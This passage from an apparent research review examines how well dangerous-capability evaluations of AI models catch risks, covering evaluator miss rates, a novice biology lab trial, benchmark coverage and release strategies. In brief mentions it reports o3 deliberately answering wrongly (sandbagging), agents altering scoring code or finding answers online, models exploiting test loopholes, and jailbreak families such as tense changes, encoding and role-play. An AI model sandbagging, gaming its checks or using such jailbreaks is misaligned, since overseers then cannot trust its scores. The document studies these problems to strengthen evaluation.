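In other evaluations, agents failed because their tools didn't work, and these errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some cases. Adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10%. Some scorers also recorded refusals as failures, although a model that refuses may be able to do the task. Logs can also reveal sandbagging, as when OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong because a good score would bring a penalty.

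These figures show that ordinary mistakes can make an evaluator substantially underestimate a model's score. They are not miss rates, because an underestimate of 16% or 17% would change a verdict only if the model was already close to the threshold. Auditors should read the logs of successes as well as failures, because some agents had found the answers online or altered the code that scored them. An auditor who checked only failures would correct scores only upwards.

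### How limited access adds to misses

Outside evaluators can do only what the developer's terms allow. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access (unrelated to forensic black-box studies), evaluators can only send prompts and read the output. White-box access also lets them examine the model's internal activity and train the model further. Information can include the developer's own test results and details of its safeguards.

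Each restriction can hide a capability. If evaluators can test only the commercial product, its safeguards may block the dangerous answers, and limits on requests may leave too few trials. Without the model's written reasoning, evaluators may find it harder to tell a refusal from an inability. If time is short, they can't fix a broken tool and rerun the test. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

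Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The lowest, black-box access with little information, might be enough for a minor update. The highest, white-box access with comprehensive information, would suit models with a large jump in capability or cases where the release depends on the results. Greater access increases the risk that someone leaks company secrets or information useful to attackers. They think developers can manage this risk with measures such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and controlled interfaces.

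The argument that more access reduces misses is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and earlier research rather than a measured miss rate. The sandbagging game offers a little direct evidence. With training access, the blue team caught Cedar and cleared Maple. But it also had 80 more hours, so access alone may not explain the improvement. The team ran out of time before it could try training on the hacking exercises that would have exposed Oak. An organiser could separate the effects by giving several teams the same positive controls and the same amount of time, but different levels of access.

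A staged procedure can also add misses when time is short. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes three tiers of testing. The first is quick automated tests, and only concerning or surprising results lead to the slower tiers, which include expert red-teaming and sometimes uplift trials. If each tier detected 90% of the dangerous models that reached it, all three would detect only 0.9³, or 73%. The institute named false negatives in the lower tiers as an open question. It could investigate them by running the later tiers on a random sample of models that the first tier did not flag.

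### Testing the evaluators

Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests to check their examiners, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar tests for AI evaluators. Accredited providers would run them under ISO/IEC 17043, an international standard for proficiency-testing providers. Where possible, they would slip test cases into evaluators' routine work, as Houston's forensic laboratory does with mock evidence. Planted models could serve as test cases, although providers would need new ones each time because published models soon become familiar to evaluators.

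A good result would show that an evaluator can apply a method, not that the method detects what it should. Kalkar and colleagues draw this distinction, citing ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. It is close to PCAST's distinction between foundational validity and validity as applied. They want separate institutions to validate methods and share test materials, and evaluators to disclose when no validated method exists for a question. They write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators currently exist.

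American states have started to regulate evaluators anyway. Kalkar and colleagues summarise three laws passed in 2026:

| Law | Main effect | What evaluators must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 (September) | Organisations can apply to the state for designation as independent verifiers, but developers don't have to hire one | "Expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
| California AB 1405 (September) | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | No competence test mentioned |
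| Illinois SB 315 (July) | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028 | Auditors must be "competent" and financially independent of the developers |

The requirements in this summary do not include evaluators knowing their own miss rate. An organisation could have qualified staff and a well-documented method and still clear most of the dangerous models it tests. California's agency could partly address this by asking applicants for results on positive and negative controls. It could not yet require them to show a miss rate below 5%, because that would take 59 suitable models and no one has that many.

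Kalkar and colleagues propose that a designation should cover only specified kinds of work, so that an organisation qualified to assess classroom tutors would not automatically be qualified to assess cyber capabilities. They would also accept "insufficient evidence" as a proper finding, so that a developer could not get a better result by withholding access. A proficiency test could check whether evaluators use that finding sensibly by including some models they do not have enough access to judge.

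Government institutes could run the first tests of this kind on one another. In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute reported that it had begun joint testing with its American counterpart. It also considered the science too immature for independent tests to certify that a system is safe. When two institutes test the same new model, they learn only whether their methods agree. If a third party included a few models with known capabilities without identifying them, the institutes would also learn which of them was right.

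## How far do results from test participants and test prompts carry over to real users?

Testing evaluators on models whose capabilities are known could show how often they miss a capability, but only with the prompts, tools and people in those tests. Users after release have different skills and aims, and often more time. Trials that give volunteers access to models, and comparisons of test prompts with real users' requests, offer some idea of how much these differences matter.

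### Why nobody can list the users

Researchers can identify forensic examiners from court records, but no record lists the people who will misuse a new model, and some of those people have not yet thought of doing so.

People who want to cause a catastrophe are probably very rare. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If one in a million of them wanted to cause a catastrophe, that would be at least 700 people, but about one in 6,500 random samples of 153 users would include one of them.

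Safety engineers normally begin by listing a product's intended uses and the ways people might misuse it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for models whose abilities depend on prompting, context and connected tools. They add that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. Even a good list would miss any misuse its writers hadn't thought of.

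Users also adapt to the model. A volunteer in a trial works on the task the researchers set, while an attacker can choose whichever route the model helps with most, abandon it if the advice turns out to be bad, and copy prompts that worked for other people. Releasing a model may also create new attackers by making an attack look feasible to people who would never otherwise have tried one. Forensic examiners don't face this problem with bullets, because the marks on a bullet don't change as examiners improve.

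A model's capabilities also change in use. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as refining the model for a particular task or letting it use more computing power while it answers. A user with enough money may therefore get better results from a model than the evaluators did, even before other companies build better tools for it.

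Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a copy can train the model further, and the developer can't take the copy back. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct solution fully restored the capabilities hidden in two models. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial described below, wrote for METR (2026) that developers may be able to tolerate some uncertainty for a few months if misuse is unlikely and they can still tighten a model's safeguards after release. They can't tighten the safeguards on copies of published weights.

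### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The 153-person trial mentioned in the first section is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices do hands-on biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran it in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

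Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus. The researchers stated only the goal of each task, so participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

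The preregistered main outcome was success at three core tasks that together resemble making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%.

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for much higher success rates, 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had little power to detect a difference between the groups. Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues put the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (a rise to about 12%) at 36%, and a tripling (a rise to about 17%) at 73%.

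The researchers fitted one statistical model to all five tasks after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. The table gives the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, so 1 means no difference.

| Estimate | Ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Three core tasks, from the statistical model | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
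| A typical task of this kind, from the statistical model | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

The first two rows cover the same three tasks but give opposite results. The statistical model behind the second row estimates each participant's skill and uses results on each task to inform its estimates for the others. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, which raises the estimate for the core tasks above 1. The second row therefore depends on the assumption that the AI models help in a broadly similar way across tasks.

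The first and third rows both end at 2.62 by coincidence, since the researchers calculated them differently. The upper end of the first row's range would fit true success rates of roughly 3% without the models and 8% with them, while the lower end would fit 9% without and 2% with. Nine successes in total are too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

The trial's best-known figure, a 1.4-fold uplift, comes from the third row. If 10% of novices could do a task unaided, the interval would allow a success rate of anywhere from 7% to 26% with AI. Under the statistical model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. A government could reasonably conclude that these AI models did not make such novices five times as likely to succeed, but it could not reasonably conclude that they made no difference.

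That upper limit is useful because people had feared larger effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk also converged after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The trial could not test their judgement about how uplift relates to outbreak risk.

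Other results in the trial were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues estimate that a gap in success at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The gap was wider among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but excluding dropouts can undo the balance that randomisation created.

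The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group had got that far. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the non-profit that ran the trial, describes the results as a positive trend. The result for the 21 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who gets far in a task is counted at every step along the way. The researchers' analysis of how far each person got suggests that AI probably helped on each of the four tasks, with probabilities from 81% to 96%.

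### Whom the novices stand for

Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers recruited them around Boston and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study.

The trial's participants are a reasonable stand-in for students or other beginners who work alone, keep fixed hours and have a laboratory ready for them. A real beginner would first have to find a laboratory and buy materials, which the trial left out. Participants also did each task separately and didn't have to use their own product from one step in the next. Their success rates therefore don't measure how many beginners could complete a whole project, with or without AI.

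Other conditions held participants back. They could not study the tasks at home, post questions on forums or ask anyone for help, and they had at most 156 hours. An attacker might have a partner and several years. It is unclear how these differences would change the uplift, as opposed to the success rate. More time might let people learn to use the models better, but it would also let the internet group catch up.

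Many participants made limited use of the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the trial, but Righetti stresses that the result still depends on both what the models could do and how well people used them.

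Heavier users were not clearly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between amount of use and success. But the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so the link could still be considerable. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show someone what to do with their hands.

SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models were also frequently wrong, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, recalls in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

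How long the result stays useful depends on why the uplift was small. Better models might change little for beginners if the main obstacle was clumsy technique, but if it was wrong answers from the models, a more accurate model could raise the uplift even if users were no more skilled. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

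### What about people with training?

The trial cannot show what AI does for trained biologists. They have less to learn from a model about basic technique, but they can spot wrong answers, ask better follow-up questions and ignore advice that a beginner would waste time on. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI systems have sped up trained researchers' work in other studies.

The choice of test participants matters because a model may help some people more than others. Suppose, for illustration, that a model raises beginners' chance of success at a dangerous project from 5% to 7%, and trained people's from 30% to 60%. Suppose also that 900 of 1,000 attackers are beginners and the other 100 are trained.

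| | Successes without the model | Successes with it | Extra successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 beginners | 45 | 63 | 18 |
| 100 trained people | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| All 1,000 | 75 | 123 | 48 |

A trial with only beginners would give a ratio of 1.4, while the ratio for all attackers is 1.64. The tenth of attackers who have training account for most of the extra successes. Researchers can't correct for this difference because they don't know what share of attackers have training or how much uplift trained people get.

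The novice trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Righetti expects trials with experts to be harder to recruit for. He also expects success to be harder to define, because expert attackers may attempt something new instead of following an established procedure. Expert trials would also need closer oversight. He wants researchers to start piloting them now.

### A large uplift at a keyboard

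*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of novices working on computers, found a much bigger effect than the laboratory trial. Its 57 participants worked on questions and problems from eight benchmarks. Ten participants without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, switching between working with AI models and working with only the internet. The other 47 had a science or engineering background and could program, and each typically did one longer task under one of the two conditions.

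Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but this figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. Hong and colleagues reported ratios of success rates, so 3.4 is the figure to compare with the 1.42 from their laboratory trial.

Even after this correction, the effect on written tasks is more than twice the best estimate for laboratory work. The two studies had broadly similar participants, none of them trained biologists, and both used models from around mid-2025. The obvious difference is the task. A model can answer a written question directly, but someone in a laboratory has to turn the answer into physical work and notice when that work fails.

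The comparison group matters as much. One of the eight benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of questions about fixing problems in laboratory work. The first three scores in this table come from Zhang and colleagues, and the fourth from the Hindustan Times article.

| Who answered | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Experts with the internet only | 22.2% |
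| Novices with AI models | 27.7% |
| The latest AI models on their own | 55–61% |

Novices with AI scored 27.7%, more than five times as high as novices without it and about a quarter higher than experts. The newest models scored about twice as high as the novices with AI when working on their own, although those models were probably newer than the ones the novices used. Depending on the comparison, an evaluator could use the 27.7% to argue that AI greatly increases what beginners can do, that it brings them roughly to the level of experts, or that they fail to use much of what it offers.

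The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as having ample time, which weakens the comparison between the two groups. The experts also worked without AI, so the study, like the laboratory trial, doesn't measure uplift for experts. Only ten people answered the multiple-choice questions, so the novices' scores depend heavily on who those ten were.

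The uplift disappeared on one benchmark, a long virology design problem, where novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because both groups had received the published paper the problem was based on, so nobody needed AI to find it. This explanation is uncertain because some models also refused to help and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. If it is right, the uplift for a real attacker could depend on whether they already have a good source.

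The two studies suggest that a model's uplift depends on the users, the task and the alternative to using the model. Righetti notes that benchmark scores had led most experts to expect more uplift than the laboratory trial found. Hong and colleagues think benchmarks may overstate what untrained novices can do with a model, while their own trial may understate what more proficient novices could achieve. Both can be true, so evaluators can't predict real use by scaling benchmark results up or down by a fixed factor.

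### Test prompts and real requests

Many evaluations use only prompts written in advance, with no participants. Kaur compared two similar benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Kaur measured similarity in two ways. One is based on the words that texts share, with more weight given to rare words. The other uses a small AI model to turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Higher scores mean more similar texts.

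| | Shared words | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark prompts compared with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts compared with user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

By either measure, benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled what users typed. This is expected, since people mostly ask chatbots for help with ordinary things. The comparison also lacks a useful baseline because it doesn't include how similar user queries are to each other. If two random user queries typically score 0.05, the low scores between benchmark prompts and user queries mainly reflect how varied real use is.

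On two other measures, the benchmarks are about as far from each other as they are from the everyday user queries. Kaur concludes that both benchmarks cover a narrow and partly redundant range of attacks. But if they overlapped much, they would probably be closer to each other than to the user queries.

Kaur cautions that the comparison is limited because the 9,089 queries represent ordinary use, not attacks. A set of harmful prompts could look nothing like everyday conversation and still closely resemble what attackers write, as its designers intended. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur considers building such a collection more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks.

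A collection of attacks noticed on earlier models would help, but it would leave out attackers who found subtler methods. Attackers who read about the collection could also avoid the methods in it.

Kaur's more fundamental point, which doesn't depend on measurements, is that a test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. Suppose a model gives harmful help whenever a request is in a particular language and never otherwise. If 0.1% of the prompts from which evaluators draw their test are in that language, a test of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the model would pass without a failure, and the evaluators would report an upper limit of 0.57%. If attackers made 40% of their requests in that language, they would get harmful help 40% of the time.

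More prompts of the same kind would eventually expose this flaw, but not a flaw triggered by a type of request the test leaves out. Evaluators need some reason to think the test covers the kinds of requests attackers will make before they can apply the limit to attackers.

### Results that age, and results that don't transfer

Developers replace their models quickly, and published evidence lags behind. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the AI models tested in academic papers with the best model publicly available at the time of each test. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index of general capability. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later and larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

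The size of that gap is uncertain because most papers don't give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The papers also cover medicine, law and other fields, so the figures don't apply directly to developers' own pre-release tests.

Only 21.2% of the full papers on models that can reason at length before answering disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, a mistake Hong and colleagues avoided by putting "Mid-2025" in their title.

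Bengio and colleagues describe another obstacle to carrying results over, which they call "jagged" performance. Leading systems can answer expert-level science questions and still miscount the objects in a picture or fail to recover from a basic error in a long piece of work. An evaluator who sees a model fail at one task therefore can't assume it will fail at a harder one, though that assumption is often reasonable for human candidates. Bengio and colleagues also find two problems in testing itself, as models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

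Their report also includes some evidence of real use from AI companies' security analyses, which indicate that criminals and state-associated groups are using AI tools in cyber operations. Evaluators can learn from these analyses about tools, targets and working habits that no volunteer in a trial would reveal. But the analyses cover only the attackers the companies detected, who may be less skilled than the ones they missed.

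## How can an evaluation be validated when its users and conditions are unknown?

Nobody can sample a model's future users, and the people and prompts in today's tests differ from future ones in ways that are hard to measure. Evaluators can therefore connect a test result to real use only by assuming how the two are related. Some of these assumptions require detailed knowledge of the users, while others require only a limit on how unusual or skilled they are. Developers can also make weaker claims, or release a model gradually and check the assumption as evidence comes in.

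### Why a clean test needs a linking assumption

Kaur also puts the last section's point about untested prompts in symbols. Let *Q* be the distribution of inputs in the test and *P* the distribution after release. Suppose the model responds harmfully to every input in some set *A* and to no others. The harm rate is then *Q*(*A*) in the test and *P*(*A*) in use. *Q*(*A*) can be almost zero while *P*(*A*) is almost one, so a test without a failure limits *Q*(*A*) but not *P*(*A*).

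Kaur compares this to surrogate endpoints in medicine. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, as blood pressure can stand in for strokes. It supports a claim about that outcome only if it predicts the outcome in the patients who will get the treatment. Medical researchers can check this against past patients' records, but AI evaluators have very few real attacks to check their tests against.

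Kaur sets three conditions for an evaluation: representative inputs, enough trials, and results that hold beyond the exact prompts tested. Kaur judges that the testing programmes of METR and the UK AI Security Institute, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, address the third condition more directly than the other two.

### Correcting for a known mix of users

Evaluators who know how real use differs from the test can correct for the difference by reweighting. If *h*(*x*) is the chance that the model responds harmfully to input *x*, then

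harm rate in use = Σ *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*).

The ratio in brackets is the weight. An input that makes up 2% of the test and 6% of real use counts three times. Few exact prompts recur, so in practice evaluators would group similar inputs or users, as in this invented example:

| Kind of user | Harm rate | Share of test | Share of real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casual | 0.1% | 80% | 60% |
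| Persistent | 1% | 15% | 30% |
| Expert | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall harm rate | | 0.73% | 1.36% |

The uncorrected test makes the model look about half as harmful as it will be in use.

As with the forensic studies, reweighting can't correct for a type of case that the test left out, and it gives an imprecise estimate when the test included only a few cases of a common type. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 test prompts are in a language that accounts for half of real requests, and the model responds harmlessly to all 1,000. The upper limit on the harm rate is 0.3% for the test as a whole. But ten harmless responses can't rule out a harm rate of 26% in that language, so the upper limit for real use is about 13%.

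Each kind of user must also have the same harm rate in the test as in real life. This assumption fails if experts in real life spend months on a task that experts in the test had an afternoon for, or if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a general theory of transportability, which covers when researchers can apply a result from one population to another. Researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark where the two populations differ. They can then work out which differences affect the result and whether they have the data to correct for them. For example, if experience changes how much a model helps, researchers cannot estimate how much it helps trained biologists by reweighting the result of the eight-week novice trial.

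Reweighting is most practical for ordinary users of a product already on sale, because the developer can learn the mix of these users from its own records. It is least practical for attackers, since nobody knows how much of the use they account for or what methods they use.

### Limiting how different real use can be

Evaluators who don't know the weights may still be willing to assume a maximum. If no input is more than *G* times as common in use as in the test, the harm rate in use is at most *G* times the harm rate in the test. With no harmful responses in 3,000 independent trials, the 95% upper limits are:

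| Largest ratio, *G* | Upper limit on the harm rate in use |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

At *G* = 1,000, the test provides no assurance at all.

Research on worst-case subpopulations, including work by John Duchi, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Hongseok Namkoong, offers another way to understand *G*. If the real users are a subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the test population, no input can be more than ten times as common among them as in the test. The limit for *G* = 10 therefore covers every subgroup of at least that size, even if evaluators don't know which one will use the model.

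Attackers may be a far smaller subgroup than that. If they make up one in a million users, a test drawn from ordinary use would need a *G* of up to a million to cover them. Evaluators can reduce *G* by including many attack-like prompts. In the last section's example, attackers wrote 40% of their requests in a language that made up 0.1% of the test's source, a ratio of 400. If evaluators raised that language's share of the test to 10%, the ratio would fall to 4.

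This is a good reason to spread test prompts over many kinds of attack, even unlikely ones. But evaluators can't calculate *G* without knowing something about real attacks, so they have to choose it by judgement. If they leave out a method because nobody thought of it, the true ratio is infinite, whatever value they chose.

### Ranges for an unknown mix

Suppose evaluators have measured the harm rate for each of the three kinds of user in the earlier example, but know nothing about how common each kind will be. The overall rate must then be between 0.1%, if everyone is a casual user, and 10%, if everyone is an expert. A little information about the mix of users narrows that range considerably.

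| Assumption about the mix | Worst case | Highest overall harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | All users are experts | 10% |
| At most 1% are experts | 1% experts, 99% persistent users | 1.09% |
| At most 1% are experts, and a further 0.5% are unlike anyone tested | 1% experts, 0.5% untested users who always get harmful help, 98.5% persistent users | 1.585% |

The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as partial identification. Researchers report the range of answers that fit the data, then show how each added assumption narrows it. Manski also warned that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. A developer that reports only "1.09%" hides that the figure depends on experts being rare.

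In this calculation, each additional 0.1% of untested users adds about 0.1 percentage points to the highest rate, as much as doubling the experts' harm rate from 10% to 20% would. An evaluator with a limited budget might therefore learn more by looking for kinds of user the test left out than by measuring the experts' harm rate more precisely.

An average is still a poor guide to catastrophic harm. If one expert's success could cause thousands of deaths, the 10% rate among experts matters more than the overall 1.09%, even if there are few experts.

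### Testing as the strongest attacker would

Evaluators can avoid estimating the mix of users and conditions by trying to elicit at least as much capability from the model as any user will. If they succeed and the model still can't do a dangerous task, then no user can do it with the model's help either. Evaluators therefore need an assumption only about the most capable user, not about the whole population.

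The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can sign and use to comply with the EU's AI Act, takes this approach. Its appendix on evaluations, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, requires evaluators to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the "misuse actors" in the developer's own risk scenarios could. Evaluators must also match the tools and software the model is likely to have in use, including those customers already use with similar models.

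An evaluation can't be validated for real-world use if it tests a weaker version of the model than users can obtain. Paskov and colleagues point out that Meta tested whether Llama 3 complied with requests for harmful content, but not what happened after someone removed its safeguards. Users can remove them cheaply with a little extra training. Meta's result was therefore poor evidence about the risk from real attackers, even if it accurately described the model as released.

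To use this approach, evaluators must decide who the strongest attacker is. The Code specifies an attacker precisely only for protecting models from theft, where it describes an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. For misuse of a released model, it lets developers choose the attacker in their own scenarios. It also suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. In that time, a team of five would put in 100 person-days, while ten attackers working for three months would put in about 600. Evaluators may have better access to the model and more experience with it, but they would need to show that this makes up for the difference.

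The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation with the Code's requirement. The entries include cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text the model could process, and weapons-related tests that allowed five attempts. But a list of techniques can't show that evaluators did as well as a capable attacker. That would take a direct comparison, such as giving a separate expert team more time and money and seeing how much further it got.

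Strong elicitation can also miss attacks that the evaluators never tried. Kaur notes that published attacks have succeeded by putting a request in the past tense, translating or encoding it, or presenting it as role-play. A model may have learned to refuse familiar wordings without learning to avoid the harm. Kaur therefore recommends holding back some families of attack until the end and reporting how much better they work than the familiar ones. A large gap would be evidence that attackers with new methods will do better than the evaluators did.

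Worst-case testing produces false alarms. If evaluators assume a well-funded state programme but the model's real users are students and small companies, the developer may restrict a model that would have done little harm. That may be the right choice when the risk is a biological weapon, but it is harder to justify for minor harms.

### How large should a safety margin be?

Evaluators usually have to allow for attackers who get more out of a model than they did, especially as tools improve after release. Developers therefore set the level that triggers concern below the capability threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes safety margins measured in months or in "effective compute", which counts both the computing power used in training and how efficiently developers use it. The developer then looks for test results that would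 suggest the model is that far below the threshold.

For example, a developer might decide to act when a model appears to be a fourfold increase in effective compute away from the threshold. It would need a warning test that models start to pass at about that point. If models pass only when they are much closer, the developer has a smaller margin than it thinks. It could check this by running the test on a series of older models of increasing size and measuring how much more effective compute separated the first model that passed from the first that had the capability. For a weapons capability, it would have to use a harmless substitute.

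A margin of this kind mainly covers further training by the developer. It covers better prompting and tools only if someone has worked out how much extra training would give the same improvement.

Better tools can raise a model's score by far more than a reasonable-looking margin allows. GPT-4 Turbo originally scored 5% but reached 71% with Project Naptime's scaffolding, so even a tenfold margin would have been too small. This case is extreme because the original test gave the model little help. The remaining gain should usually be smaller after strong elicitation, so a margin works best when added to good testing.

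The EU Code requires a margin but doesn't give a number. Developers must account for capability gains that may come after the assessment, weak elicitation, and safeguards that attackers get around. They must also consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is close to the evaluators' error rate. As an earlier section explained, nobody has measured that rate on enough models whose capabilities are known. Until someone does, developers have to base this part of the margin on individual mistakes that have come to light.

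### Limiting the claim to stated conditions

A developer can also avoid assumptions about unknown users by making no claim about them. Kalkar and colleagues propose that every finding should apply only within a written "evaluation boundary". The boundary records:

- the version of the system and the software connected to it
- its permitted and excluded uses
- its users, and which decisions people make
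- the data and outside tools that affect its results
- the safeguards in place
- anything the evaluators did not review

Kalkar and colleagues propose that a finding should apply only to a defined service, never to a developer or a family of models. The finding would not automatically carry over to a new version, a different group of customers or another country. They also think the need for evaluation depends on how a model is used. A model may need an independent evaluation if it screens job applicants but not if it drafts emails.

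A narrow claim is easier to support because evaluators can study the people and conditions it covers. A hospital that plans to give 200 trained staff access to a model can list them, test a random sample and control which tools they have. Ordinary statistics apply in this case because the deployment population is known.

The approach is much weaker against deliberate misuse, because attackers ignore a list of permitted uses. A developer's claim that a model is safe for vetted security teams is useful only while the developer can keep everyone else from using the model.

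The boundary should therefore include conditions that the developer can enforce, such as who has an account, which tools the model can call and which filters are switched on. The Code similarly requires developers to tell the EU's AI Office about foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold. For a model cleared for vetted users, one such condition would be opening it to the public.

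### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a small group and expands it if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a mistaken clearance, since the developer can still change the safeguards or withdraw the model before most people have it. The Code lists staged release among its examples of safety measures, along with delaying publication of a model's weights.

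Experts generally support staged deployment, but they support monitoring more strongly. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed expert opinion on a scale where 2 meant strong agreement. Staged deployment averaged 1.3, while close monitoring of deployed systems and repeated tests for dangerous capabilities after deployment each averaged 1.7. The survey did not measure whether these practices prevent harm.

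The evidence from each stage of a staged release depends on who has access. If 10,000 vetted professionals use a model and none misuses it, the 95% upper confidence limit on the misuse rate among such professionals is about 0.03%. But vetting is meant to exclude attackers, who are the users that matter most in the next stage. Stricter vetting therefore makes the first group's behaviour a worse predictor of misuse after access widens.

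A developer could instead invite people at random from a waiting list. The first users would then resemble the later ones, so evaluators could extrapolate from one stage to the next. But if one person in a million is a potential attacker, a random group of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including one. If it does, the developer has given an attacker early access to a model it was unsure about.

Staging is therefore better at finding common problems than rare attackers. Ordinary users will quickly discover a filter that fails on everyday wording or a tool that lets the model do more than intended. But an attack that takes three months to prepare can't show up in a two-week stage, and a patient attacker may wait for wider access.

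### Tests built from real requests

Evaluators can build a test for a new model from the requests people sent to an earlier one. They would remove personal details, send the requests to the new model and score its answers. This makes the linking assumption much easier to accept, because it requires only that the new model's users will resemble the earlier model's.

A simple random sample would still contain few attacks. If one request in a million is an attack, a sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Evaluators can use a filter to find suspicious requests, test more of those, and reweight the results. In a hypothetical set of 10 million requests, suppose the filter flags 10,000:

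| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests in the records | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Requests tested on the new model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers | 50 | 0 |
| Harmful answers expected in the full set | 500 | 0 |
| Upper limit for the full set (95% confidence) | about 630 | about 30,000 |

All the harmful answers came from flagged requests, but almost all of the uncertainty comes from unflagged ones. Evaluators who tested only flagged requests would miss this. To reduce the larger limit, they would have to test many more unflagged requests or improve the filter.

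Old requests also become less suitable for testing as models change. In a long conversation, each message responds to the old model's last answer, so later messages may make no sense if the new model answers differently. More importantly, people ask for what they think a model can do. Few users would ask a chatbot to break into a network on its own, but they might ask a capable agent. Records from an old model are therefore good evidence about familiar uses but weak evidence about a new capability, which is usually the reason for the evaluation.

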